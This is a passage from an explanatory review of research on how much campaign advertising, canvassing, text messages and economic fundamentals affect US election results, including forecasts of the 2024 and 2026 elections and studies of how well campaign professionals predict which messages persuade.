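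According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing averaged 4.7 points higher in weeks when the advertisements ran and 0.2 points lower the week after. Radio made no significant difference. At full volume, television advertising raised his standing by about six points and cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter won over if the election took place that week.

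Kalla and Broockman think that spending everything at the end of a campaign would also fail, even though the effects of advertising fade quickly, because advertisements have stopped working by then. For television, their evidence comes from two experiments. The Texas results are consistent with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of nearly five, while a 2016 test ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. They acknowledge that they have less evidence on television than on mail or canvassing.

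They also found a few cases of persuasion close to a general election. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its view, many of whom didn't realise that their Republican senator often disagreed with them. It then sent leaflets about the senator's record only to those voters, and support for the senator's opponent rose by 3.9 points.

In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over an unpopular law governing which bathrooms transgender people could use. An early experiment suggested that the flyers won over Black voters but put off white voters, so the canvassing group dropped many white voters from its lists. In Ohio that year, canvassers used early tests to decide whom to visit, and then raised support for Hillary Clinton by about 2.8 points, an estimate based on tracking opinion over time rather than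 on a randomised comparison.

In all three cases, one candidate had taken unusual or unpopular positions, and a well-funded organisation had worked hard to find the people who would care. Few campaigns can do the same, because most voters don't answer surveys and large early experiments are expensive. Kalla and Broockman also warn that, with dozens of estimates, a few would appear to show persuasion by chance. But they report in their summary for campaigners that the groups Working America found by experiment stayed persuadable until election day.

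### Why a party label leaves so little to add

A campaign can change someone's vote by telling them something new or by making them care more about something they already know. Kalla and Broockman argue that both become very difficult as a general election approaches. After months of news coverage, voters have already heard most of the relevant facts and remembered the ones that interest them. They have also heard the other side's reply, so it is hard for any one argument to stand out.

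Party labels also limit how much campaigns can change votes. Americans' opinions on issues now match their party more closely than they used to, so a Democrat who learns more about a Republican candidate's policies will usually find more reasons to vote for the Democrat. A leaflet is most likely to persuade "cross-pressured" voters, who agree with one party on some important issues and with the other party on others, but there are fewer of these voters than there used to be, and not many in total.

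In North Carolina, the flyers that criticised the governor also endorsed a candidate for the state Supreme Court, whose party did not appear on the ballot. Support for that candidate rose by about nine points, compared with about four for the candidate for governor. The same canvassers delivered both messages to the same homes, and the effect was larger in the contest without party labels, as the theory predicts. But the margins of error overlap, and some people may still have had the flyer at hand when they answered the survey.

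The zero effects could arise because voters stick with their party whatever they learn, or because the campaign has nothing to tell them that they don't already know. Both explanations predict zero effect in November. Their predictions differ when a message contains a fact that is new to the voter, because a loyal partisan would ignore it and an open-minded voter would take it into account.

*When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) reports four survey experiments on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. Voters changed their minds more about the candidate they knew less about. *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters* (Grossmann, 2022), a podcast with Kalla, describes specific information about Joe Biden as especially persuasive.

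That fits Bartels's model, in which a message has more influence when people have little other information. It also means that party loyalty alone doesn't explain the findings of no effect. A campaigner who found a relevant fact that a particular voter had never heard would have some room to persuade them, even in a presidential race. However, the people in these experiments had to look at the message, and the voters canvassed in Ohio had weeks to forget what they had heard.

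### How much advertisements differ

An average effect near zero could hide some excellent advertisements and some that backfire. Vavreck, whose tug-of-war comparison implies that a better strategy would win votes, tested this possibility with Coppock and Hill during the 2016 presidential election. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020) reports their 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, the polling firm YouGov recruited a new national sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people and showed each person either one or two of that week's most prominent advertisements or a car insurance commercial. The participants then rated the candidates and said how they would vote.

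On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the direction its makers wanted, a tiny but statistically significant effect. The effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. These results come from survey experiments, so a viewer at home would probably react even less.

Coppock and colleagues found no clear difference in effect between attack and positive advertisements, between candidates' and outside groups' advertisements, or between Democratic, Republican and independent viewers. In one of their analyses, the effect on votes shrank by about 0.9 points with each month that passed, in line with Kalla and Broockman's findings on timing. Democrats responded more to Democratic advertisements than to Republican ones, but Republicans showed no similar preference.

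They conclude that advertisements don't vary much in their effects, but their estimates allow skill to matter more than that suggests. They estimate that the true effect on votes varies between advertisements with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. If so, an advertisement one standard deviation above average would add 2.7 points, nearly four times the average, and some would lose votes. The variation could also be much smaller, because the data are almost compatible with every advertisement having the same effect.

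The published article tested whether the effect on votes was the same across advertisements and groups of viewers, and reported a P value of 0.96, which would mean that the results varied no more than expected by chance. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*, a list of eight corrections, gives the correct figure as 0.096. If all the effects were equal, variation at least this large would occur only about one time in ten. The corrections don't change the article's conclusions, but this one weakens the evidence that the effects are uniform.

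With a sample of about 1,000 people a week, the researchers could rule out that an advertisement had moved ten percent of voters. They couldn't reliably detect a shift of two or three percent, which is about as much as a very good advertisement is likely to produce.

### Six weeks without political advertisements

Most experiments add one message to everything else voters see, but *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment that removed political advertisements. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with other advertisements. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

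Facebook users in the comparison group saw an average of 132 political advertisements over those weeks. Removing them had no detectable effect on what people knew about politics, how much they disliked the other party, what they thought of Donald Trump or whether they trusted the election. The researchers could rule out a change of more than about 0.7 percentage points in the share who said they had voted.

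Of the presidential advertisements on Facebook, 46% asked for money and only 26% tried to persuade. Campaigns showed their advertisements mainly to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer than people who had already decided. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the advertising the campaigns bought, but it provides little evidence about what the same money could have done if they had spent it on persuasion.

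Allcott and colleagues' best estimate is that Facebook advertising gave each party two extra net votes for every 100 of its own supporters on the platform, where a person who switches sides counts as two. The interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2, so the true figure may be zero. But each party had spent only about $1.39 more per supporter than its rival had, so the best estimate equals about 14 net votes per $1,000, and they can rule out more than 30. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they compare that upper limit with an earlier estimate of six votes per $1,000 for television.

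An ad campaign whose effect is too small for one of the largest experiments on political advertising to detect could therefore be a better buy than television. The effect would also be hard to see in the election result, because the two parties' gains would largely offset each other.

Support for Trump rose slightly when Meta removed only the advertisements aimed at people on lists supplied by campaigns, or at people similar to them, which could suggest that targeting mattered. Removing every political advertisement, including those, did not have the same effect, and the researchers think the difference was chance.

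Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested Facebook and Instagram advertisements in the 2018 elections by comparing official vote counts in precincts with and without the advertisements. They too found a very small effect on the Democratic vote share.

### Getting supporters to vote

Campaigns have had more success raising turnout than changing people's votes, even with contact as slight as a text message. In 2026 researchers published the largest experiment so far on text messages, involving about 7.1 million people, which they had run with the non-profit Vote.org during the 2018 midterm elections. The messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

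Messages that only encouraged early voting led people to vote earlier but did not increase turnout. Katherine Haenschen, one of the researchers, said that an effective message had to mention election day and the social side of voting, for example by reminding people that voting records are public.

Text messages may raise turnout more among people who vote less often. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages? (2024)* describes a national experiment in which reminders raised turnout among Finns aged 18 to 29 by about 0.9 percentage points. The effect was largest among people who seldom voted but cared about voting.

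Texting and late persuasion may have similar effects on the vote margin, although political scientists usually describe texting as a small success and late persuasion as a failure. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact near a general election moves 1.3 voters per 1,000 to the candidate's side, a net gain of 2.6 votes. A text message sent only to the candidate's supporters would add 2.5 votes per 1,000.

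We can be confident in the turnout estimate but not in the persuasion estimate, because turnout is much easier to measure. American states publish lists of who voted, so researchers can check turnout for millions of people. Because ballots are secret, persuasion experiments have to ask people about their vote, which is slow and expensive and limits most studies to a few thousand voters. Some of the difference between a "small but real" effect on turnout and a "zero" effect on persuasion is due to sample size.

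Face-to-face contact seems to gain more votes when it aims at mobilisation than at persuasion. On the estimates above, 100 conversations aimed at persuasion would yield about 1.2 net votes, and 100 aimed at turning out supporters would yield about two. Kalla and Broockman think campaigns may be spending too little on turnout. But a campaign has only so many supporters who might stay at home, and large persuasive effects, if anyone could produce them, would change many more election results.

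### One more contact, or the whole campaign

Nearly all of these experiments measure a *marginal effect*, the difference that one more leaflet, visit or advertisement makes to people already living through a campaign. The *total effect* is the difference between the whole campaign and no campaign. The total effect can be large even when the marginal effect is near zero, and this could happen in two ways.

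Effects too small to measure might add up. If each contact moved 0.1% of voters and an average voter received 30 of them, the campaign would shift the vote by three points. An experimenter who asked people how they had voted would need about two million people in each group to distinguish an effect of 0.1 points from zero, unless other information about them predicted their votes well. No experiment described here is nearly that large. The combined effect of a campaign on turnout can be large. By Enos and Fowler's estimate, the whole 2012 ground campaign raised turnout in the most heavily targeted states about 30 times as much as a single text message does.

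Alternatively, the first few contacts might have a large effect and the hundredth none. Kalla and Broockman reply that contact still persuades voters in hard-fought primaries and ballot measures, and that most of the voters their canvassers visited had received no other persuasive visit. This is good evidence that voters were not simply tired of visits from canvassers. It doesn't show that they lacked information, because a voter who has never been canvassed may have heard the same arguments on television all summer.

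Coppock and colleagues tested whether advertisements work less well on people who have already seen many, by comparing battleground states, where television is full of campaign advertisements, with the rest of the country. They found no statistically significant difference, and suggest that an extra advertisement may work equally well however many people have already seen. But their best estimate is that its effect on votes was 1.7 percentage points smaller in the battlegrounds, a gap more than twice the average effect of 0.7 points. That estimate is noisy, but it doesn't rule out that advertisements lose their effect as people see more of them.

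Allcott and colleagues came closest to measuring the total effect of campaigning, because they removed a whole form of advertising at once. Their participants still had television, news, leaflets, friends and posts from politicians, and most of the campaign had already passed when the experiment began. Kalla and Broockman suggest going further by persuading a party to choose at random which legislative districts it campaigns in, or which strategy it uses in each one.

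Real campaigns could also achieve less than the experiments suggest. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that researchers will probably overestimate a message's effect if they isolate it from the noise of an election or test it before people are thinking as partisans. This criticism applies mainly to survey experiments and early contact, and much less to the canvassing studies of autumn 2016, which took place amid that noise.

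If the total effect of a modern campaign is close to zero, even a brilliant campaigner can improve almost nothing. But if the total effect is large and only the last contact is worthless, because everyone has already heard the message, then a clever new message or outreach to a neglected group of voters could still be valuable.

The evidence is also mostly American, from a country with two well-known parties and very loyal voters. Allcott and colleagues compare their result with experiments elsewhere by calculating the votes gained per 1,000 times an advertisement appeared on someone's screen. In a state election in Berlin, the figure was about 0.9, within the range of their own estimates for the United States. In Mexican local elections, it was about 23 for advertisements about how well the mayor's party had governed. That would be enormous by American standards, but the standard error is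 14, so the true effect may also be zero.

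## How well the economy and party loyalty predict elections

Nobody has randomised a whole presidential campaign, so researchers have to estimate its effect from past results. If conditions that exist before the campaign starts predict the vote to within a point or two, differences between campaigns can't usually shift the vote by much more than that. Political scientists call these conditions the *fundamentals*. They include economic growth, party loyalty and how long the president's party has been in power.

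### Building a forecast from past elections

Most American models predict what share of the two-party vote the president's party will win. The forecaster records the fundamentals for each past election, uses regression to find the weights that would have come closest to the results, and applies those weights to the fundamentals for the next election.

Mongrain and Stegmaier's *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* reports that most models have relied mainly on the economy and the president's popularity. They usually measure recent change in the national economy, rather than its level of prosperity or voters' own finances. Some forecasters also include how long the president's party has held the White House, because voters tend to be lenient after four years and much less forgiving after eight. A measure is useful only if records go back decades and new figures come out before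 election day, which is one reason economic statistics are so common in these models.

The economist Douglas Hibbs's "Bread and Peace" model has only two ingredients, income growth and deaths in war. Hibbs (2007), in *The Economy, the War in Iraq and the 2004 Presidential Election*, gives an equation that amounts to

**vote = α + β₁ × growth + β₂ × deaths**

| Term | Meaning | Estimate, 1952–2004 |
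|---|---|---|
| vote | The incumbent party's percentage of the two-party vote | |
| α | The share it would get with no income growth and no war deaths | 46.2 |
| growth | Average annual growth over the term in income per person, after tax and inflation | |
| β₁ | Points of vote share for each point of growth | 3.61 |
| deaths | American military deaths, in thousands, in wars the country chose to enter | |
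| β₂ | Points of vote share for each thousand deaths | −0.307 |

Recent growth counts for more in the average:

**growth = Σ λʲgⱼ / Σ λʲ**

Here gⱼ is the annualised growth rate j quarters before the election, j runs from 0 to 14, and λ is 0.914. Growth a year earlier therefore counts about 30% less, so a government that could time a boom would want it late in the term. The election quarter gets only a third of its normal weight, because Americans vote early in November.

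In 2004, when George W. Bush sought re-election, growth had averaged 1.72% and 1,130 Americans had died in Iraq. The prediction is

46.2 + 3.61 × 1.72 − 0.307 × 1.13 ≈ 52.1

and Bush received 51.24%. By this estimate, the war had cost him about a third of a point. In 1968, by contrast, nearly 29,000 deaths in Vietnam would have cost the Democrat Hubert Humphrey about nine points, and he lost with 49.6%. In peacetime, the incumbent party breaks even at about 1% growth a year.

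The model has no separate term for party loyalty, but loyalty is reflected in the narrow range of results. The incumbent party's vote share stayed between 44.6% and 61.8% in these elections, whatever happened to incomes.

Across the 14 elections from 1952 to 2004, Hibbs's average error is 1.49 points, and 11 of the predictions are within 1.4 points. But Hibbs chose the weights to fit these same elections, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Predicting a future election is a better test. In *Obama's Reelection Prospects under "Bread and Peace" Voting* (2012), Hibbs wrote that no other outside variable systematically affected the presidential vote. The model predicted 47.2% for Barack Obama, as Reason's *"Bread and Peace" Model Predicts Obama Loss* reported before the election. Obama won with about 52%, nearly five points more than predicted.

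### Why polls swing when results are predictable

In *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable When Votes Are so Predictable?* (1993), Gelman and King studied 67,000 responses from 49 polls taken during the 1988 race. They argue that polls swing early on because voters have not yet learned from the campaign where the candidates stand. In their view, people asked early in the year answer from whatever information they have, but by November they vote according to their "enlightened preferences", so campaigns are necessary to produce the predictable result.

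Suppose that informed voters would favour the Republican by 54% to 46%. In July, 60% of voters answer the pollster on that basis and 40% go by the week's headlines, which have been so good for the Democrat that these voters split 70 to 30. The Democrat then polls 55.6%. By November only 5% still go by the headlines, and even if those headlines are just as favourable, the Democrat gets 47.2%. An 11-point lead has turned into a defeat by nearly six points, although what voters want from a president hasn't changed. (These figures are invented.)

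Kaplan, Park and Gelman (2011), in *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns*, contrast this account with the common view of a campaign as a random walk, in which support is always equally likely to rise or fall. In a random walk, a candidate who gains three points in July keeps them, on average, until November. If opinion returns to the fundamentals instead, most of that gain disappears. The effect of Rick Perry's television advertisements in Texas faded quickly, which looks more like a return to the fundamentals.

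Mongrain and Stegmaier point out that voters still need information about the government's record before they can vote as the models predict, and that parties campaign largely on conditions they didn't choose. A challenger who said nothing about a recession might not benefit from it.

Researchers writing for the London School of Economics (LSE) argue that most people could connect the state of the economy with their vote at any time, without a campaign to teach them, but have no reason to make the effort for a pollster months before the election. They tested this using daily interviews with Americans during the 2000 campaign, looking at whether respondents were motivated to treat the question like a real choice. If they are right, the approach of election day causes much of the effect that Gelman and King attribute to campaigns. Some of the persuasion that experimenters measure in summer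 would also be a change in careless answers, which would help to explain why so little of it lasts until November.

### The 2024 presidential forecasts

Nine of the forecasts that Mongrain and Stegmaier collected predicted the two-party vote share of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024. They ranged from 47.2% to 54.5% and averaged 50.3%. Harris received 49.19%, according to East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*, so the average forecast was 1.1 points too high. The typical individual forecast was wrong by 1.8 points.

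The closest forecast, 49.1%, came from Brad Lockerbie of East Carolina University, whose model relies on how pessimistic voters are about the economy. One accurate forecast is weak evidence for a model, though, because when nine forecasts are spread over seven points, one will probably land close to the result. The largest error, more than five points, came from the Iowa Electronic Markets, where traders bet money on the outcome. That is not a fundamentals forecast, and without it the average error falls to 1.4 points.

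These are small errors for a forecast made months ahead, but they were larger than Donald Trump's lead. Harris fell 0.8 points short of half the two-party vote, so the average forecast picked the wrong winner of the popular vote. The Electoral College, made up of electors from each state, chooses the president, and a candidate needs 270 electors to win. Five of the eight forecasts of the Electoral College result correctly had Trump winning. The eight forecasts gave Harris between 168 and 318 electors. She won 226, exactly what one model had predicted.

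### The 2026 midterms

All 435 seats in the House of Representatives were at stake in the November 2026 midterms, halfway through Trump's second term. The president's party had lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms since the Second World War, according to Michael Traugott of the University of Michigan. Forecasters therefore disagreed mainly about how many seats the Republicans would lose.

The simplest models predicted heavy losses for the president's party. Traugott describes one by the political scientists Lewis-Beck and Tien that uses only the president's approval rating and recent income growth. The political scientist Seth Masket added the number of seats the president's party already held. In *Democrats are still likely to flip the House, but it's close*, Masket (2026) predicted a Democratic gain of 46 seats, which he called "wildly out of line" with other predictions.

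Forecasters who used more information mostly expected smaller gains. FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* combined polls, fundraising, past results and expert ratings. In September, two policy institutes published estimates that accounted for redistricting by Republican states: the German Marshall Fund in *The US Midterm Elections Enter the Homestretch* (2026) and Brookings in *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026).

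| Forecast | Date | Democratic gain in seats |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | October 2025 | 28 |
| Lewis-Beck and Tien, updated | February 2026 | 49 |
| Masket | May 2026 | 46 |
| FiftyPlusOne | August 2026 | 15 |
| German Marshall Fund | September 2026 | 15–20 |
| Brookings | September 2026 | 25–30 |
| **Result** | **November 2026** | **at least 45** |

Lee (2026) reports in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* that Democrats had won 260 seats by early December, up from 215 in 2024, with two races undecided. The result was above FiftyPlusOne's August range of 211 to 253 seats.

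Two equations with two or three variables were more accurate than forecasters who had polls, fundraising totals and district maps. That is impressive, but it was partly luck. Masket's model ignored redistricting, which he reported gained the Republicans about six seats. On the old map the Democrats might have gained 50 or more, and his forecast would have been too low. Lewis-Beck and Tien's figure rose by 21 seats in four months as Trump's approval fell, so its accuracy depends on which version one counts. Fundamentals had also failed to predict the 2022 result, when Americans' real incomes fell sharply under Joe Biden but the Democrats lost only nine House seats.

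The final polls also underestimated the Democrats' lead in the national House vote. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that the polls had the Democrats ahead by about 9 points, when they were on track to win by about 14. Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026) describes the lead as the largest for either party since 1974. On election day, one academic team expected the Democrats to win 54.0% of the two-party vote, according to Fisher's *US midterms 2026* (2026), but they won about 57%.

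*The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) counts more than a dozen such victories. Morris found that Democrats beat their polls by almost the same average amount in races for the Senate (3.3 points), the House (3.3) and governor (3.2), which suggests a national cause rather than brilliant campaigns by the winners. He attributes most of the polling error to turnout, saying pollsters reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote.

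Local skill can matter more in individual races. Polls underestimated Senator Jon Ossoff in Georgia by almost 10 points, and Democrats in Texas and North Carolina by about 9. But a gap between a poll and a result cannot show whether a campaign got its supporters to vote or whether they were already angry enough to do so.

### What so few elections can show

Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, argue that most fundamentals forecasts overstate how well past elections can predict the next one. Forecasters generally overlook uncertainty about the weights they estimate, the model they choose, and how the popular vote will translate into an Electoral College result.

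Hibbs's model shows the first problem. It estimates four numbers from 14 elections, so the weight on growth, 3.61, could plausibly be anything from 2.2 to 5.0. The model's typical error implies a 95% range of at least 5 points on either side of a prediction, even before allowing for uncertainty in the weights. For Bush in 2004, that range runs from about 47%, a clear defeat, to about 57%, a landslide.

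Choosing a model adds uncertainty that the margin of error doesn't reflect. Someone who tests 20 irrelevant variables on past elections has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes the usual test for statistical significance. The economist Ray Fair, who published an early model in 1978, kept revising it as new elections came in. By Hibbs's account, Fair changed the period over which he measured growth, altered and then dropped a time trend, and added a variable for the world wars. He also added a count of "good news" quarters, those with growth above 2.9%, and later raised that threshold to 3.2%. Fair acknowledged "much searching over many years". In 1992 his model still overestimated the elder George Bush's margin by about 20 points.

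Hibbs is a rival of Fair's, and his model is open to a milder form of the same criticism. Its war term depends almost entirely on two elections, 1952 and 1968. He also used statistical experiments to choose the rule that voters don't blame a new president for first-term deaths in an inherited war.

Other respected forecasters failed in 1992. Lewis-Beck and Rice predicted that Bush would win 57.5% of the electoral votes, according to The American Prospect, but he won 31%.

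Forecasts that give probabilities are even harder to check. In *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026), Morris, who built that model, reports that its final forecast gave the Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House, while the most cautious forecaster gave them 84%. He ranks his own forecast first by a score that rewards confidence in the right answer, so a forecast of 100% would have scored even better. In 20 House elections, the favourite would lose about three if its true chance were 84% each time, and fewer than one if it were 98%. Telling the two apart would take decades, because House elections happen only every two years.

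### What the unexplained part contains

Any difference in campaign skill should show up in the gap between a model's prediction and the result, along with everything else the model leaves out. In Hibbs's model, that gap has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points of vote share. If skill were unrelated to everything else and caused half of the variance, an advantage of one standard deviation in skill would be worth about 1.7 points. If skill caused all of it, the same advantage would be worth 2.4 points, or nearly five points of margin. These are upper limits, and they are larger than "minimal effects" suggests.

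Hibbs's two largest prediction errors show how hard it is to separate a candidate's skill from other influences on the vote. Bill Clinton did 4.8 points better than predicted in 1996, and Al Gore did 4.5 points worse in 2000. Hibbs called it "entirely ad hoc and without scientific standing" to attribute these errors to a charming Clinton and a wooden Gore, though he was tempted to do so.

Time in office would also explain these two errors. Clinton was seeking his party's second term in 1996 and Gore its third in 2000, and other models include a penalty for seeking a third term. Across Hibbs's 14 elections, parties seeking a second term did 0.9 points better than predicted on average, and parties seeking a third or later term did 0.9 points worse. Most of that difference comes from 1996 and 2000, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

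Predictions based on fundamentals may also include some effects of political skill. If strong candidates wait for a year that favours their party, a model will overstate the economy's effect by including votes that the candidates won. Approval ratings are a bigger problem, because a president who explains policies well may have a higher rating, and a model that uses the rating will include the resulting votes in the effect of fundamentals. Hibbs leaves such measures out because the economy and wars affect them too, so they reveal little about ultimate causes. An accurate forecast from approval ratings is therefore weaker evidence against the importance of political skill than an equally accurate forecast from incomes alone.

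The limit also applies only to the difference between two campaigns, since equal efforts cancel out. These models can't predict what would happen if one side stopped campaigning, because every election in the data had two active campaigns.

### What half a point is worth

A small gain in votes can be a large gain in power, because the winner takes the whole office. Suppose that forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points of vote share, and that a candidate needs 50% to win. Then

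**chance of winning = Φ((expected share − 50) / 3)**

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The table shows the effect of a campaign improvement that adds half a point to the candidate's share.

| Expected share | Chance of winning | Chance with half a point more | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 56.6% | 6.6 points |
| 53% | 84.1% | 87.8% | 3.7 points |
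| 56% | 97.7% | 98.5% | 0.8 points |

The same improvement raises the chance of winning about eight times as much in an even race as in one where the candidate expects 56% of the vote. In an even race, it also helps more when forecasts are more accurate. With a forecast error of 1 point instead of 3, half a point would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 69%. Campaigning can therefore still affect who wins a close race when forecasts are accurate.

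Gelman and King write that the campaign seems irrelevant "except in very close elections". Such elections are common. In seven of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024, the incumbent party received between 48.5% and 51.5% of the two-party vote.

In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Gore would have become president if 269 of Bush's Florida voters had switched to him. Texting about 215,000 more of Gore's supporters there would have produced 537 more votes for him, at the rate measured in the Vote.org experiment.

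In 2016 Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined 78,000 votes or so. If about 39,000 of his voters there, roughly 0.3% of everyone who voted in the three states, had switched to Hillary Clinton, she would have become president. She won more votes than Trump nationally, so her campaign needed to persuade only slightly more people, and only in those three states.

How close an election will be is much clearer in hindsight. Hibbs's equation predicts 54.75% of the vote for Gore, which, with a 3-point error, gives him a 94% chance of winning. An adviser who trusted the equation would have expected an extra half-point of the vote to raise that chance by less than two percentage points, yet a few hundred votes decided the election. Because campaigns can't know in advance which race or state will be that close, they have to spread their effort over many that won't be.

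This helps to explain why parties spend a billion dollars on a presidential race even though each advertisement changes so few votes. Among 150 million voters, gaining half a percentage point of vote share means getting 750,000 people to switch sides, which is worth 1.5 million net votes. At the Facebook experiment's best estimate of 14 net votes per $1,000, that would cost about $107 million, if the ads remained equally effective as spending grew. A party might well pay that to raise its chance of winning an even race from 50% to 57%. Its rival has the same incentive, and if both spend the money, the chances return to 50%.

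Fisher reports estimates that the Democrats needed to lead the national vote by about four points to win half the seats in the 2026 House elections, and they led by about 14. The Republicans could have run a campaign several points better and still have lost the House.

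## Whether better campaigners win more votes

Equal campaigns cancel out, so it is hard to judge campaign skill from election results. If voters are split 50–50 and each campaign persuades 2% of the electorate to switch to its side, the result is still 50–50. If only one side campaigns, it wins 52–48. If both campaign but one is 50% more effective, that side wins 51–49. Researchers who want to know whether better campaigning wins votes therefore look for unequal contests, or compare a good message, target list or candidate with an ordinary one.

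### When one side advertises more

Sides and Vavreck, who wrote *The Gamble*, later studied unequal advertising with the political scientist Christopher Warshaw. They gathered results from more than 4,500 American races between 2000 and 2018. They counted how many more television ads one party ran than the other in each county during the last two months of the race.

Campaigns may advertise most where they already expect to do well, which would make advertising look more effective than it is. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. For example, Indiana County and Cambria County in Pennsylvania are both largely rural, and both gave Mitt Romney about 58% of the vote in 2012. But Indiana County gets its television from Pittsburgh and Cambria County gets its from Johnstown and Altoona, so their residents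 can see very different numbers of political advertisements.

In presidential races, a simple comparison of counties suggests that 100 extra advertisements add 0.158 percentage points to a candidate's vote share. In the strictest comparison of neighbouring counties, the estimated gain is 0.018 points, about a ninth as much.

| Office | Gain in vote share from 100 more advertisements than the opponent | Gain from moving from an extreme disadvantage to an extreme advantage |
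|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 points | 0.5 points |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1.35 |
| House | 0.08–0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 1.5 |

Advertisements have larger effects in races for lower offices because voters know less about the candidates. In one set of surveys, nearly half of respondents couldn't place their House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. The researchers found little sign that advertising worked by changing which party's supporters turned out.

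The cost per vote was about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. At those prices, a Senate candidate who outspent an opponent by $2 million would gain about 10,000 votes. Vavreck told The New Republic that the effects of advertising fade quickly, but that "small does not mean inconsequential, especially in a close race".

These results support the idea that equal campaigns cancel out, because votes did shift when one side had an advantage. However, the researchers counted advertisements without judging their quality, so they mainly measured the effect of spending. The results still allow a rough estimate of the effect of skill. If a presidential campaign runs 5,000 advertisements in a market, an AI that made each one twice as persuasive would have the same effect as another 5,000 advertisements, or about one point of vote share. This assumes that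 gains stay proportional to the number of advertisements, which was roughly true except at very high volumes. A rival without the AI could match the improvement by buying more airtime.

### Professionals are poor judges of messages

Campaigns pay consultants to judge what will persuade people. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested how good that judgment is in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They took 172 written messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt, from sources including advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts.

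Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes an experiment with 23,167 participants that measured the effects of political messages. Some read messages on three issues each, a randomly chosen control group read none, and then everyone gave their opinions. The researchers also asked 1,524 people who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict which messages would work best. Of these, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. More than 21,000 members of the public made predictions too.

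Practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, but once Broockman and colleagues allowed for that, the practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate. Neither long experience nor expertise on the issue helped.

Measurement noise may explain part of the poor performance. Each message had fewer than 400 observations on average, so even a perfect forecaster would sometimes have disagreed with the results. But the same noise affected both groups, so it can't easily explain why professionals did no better than members of the public.

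The experiment also leaves out some of what consultants do. Political organisations had already chosen all 172 messages, presumably after discarding the worst ideas. Someone who can't rank professional messages might still be able to reject bad ones, or write better ones than an amateur. And the messages were about issues rather than candidates.

Experts do better in some other fields. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural-science practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were both more accurate than the laypeople, though all three groups overestimated the effects. Experts have also beaten the public at forecasting which interventions would reduce hostility between the parties. Political judgement can therefore be useful, but it may add very little to the choice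 between professionally written campaign messages.

### What campaigns gain by testing

A campaign can test its advertisements on a few thousand people and run the one that works best. Testing is worthwhile only if advertisements differ in how well they work. Coppock and colleagues' experiments in 2016 covered only 49 advertisements, too few to settle whether they do.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses far more data. Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for campaigns, gave the researchers data from every test it had run of videos about candidates during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive covers 617 advertisements, 146 experiments and more than 500,000 people. Because it was complete, campaigns couldn't hide their failures or keep their successes secret.

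In each experiment, participants watched either a political advertisement or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The measured effects vary more between advertisements than the true effects do, because some of the variation is chance. Hewitt and colleagues statistically removed the chance variation to estimate how much the true effects vary.

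| Races | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Below the presidency, 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Below the presidency, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Presidential, 2020 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The differences between advertisements are tiny in absolute terms, but large compared with the average effect. Across the archive, the standard deviation is about half the average, so one advertisement is often 50% more persuasive than another that cost the same to broadcast.

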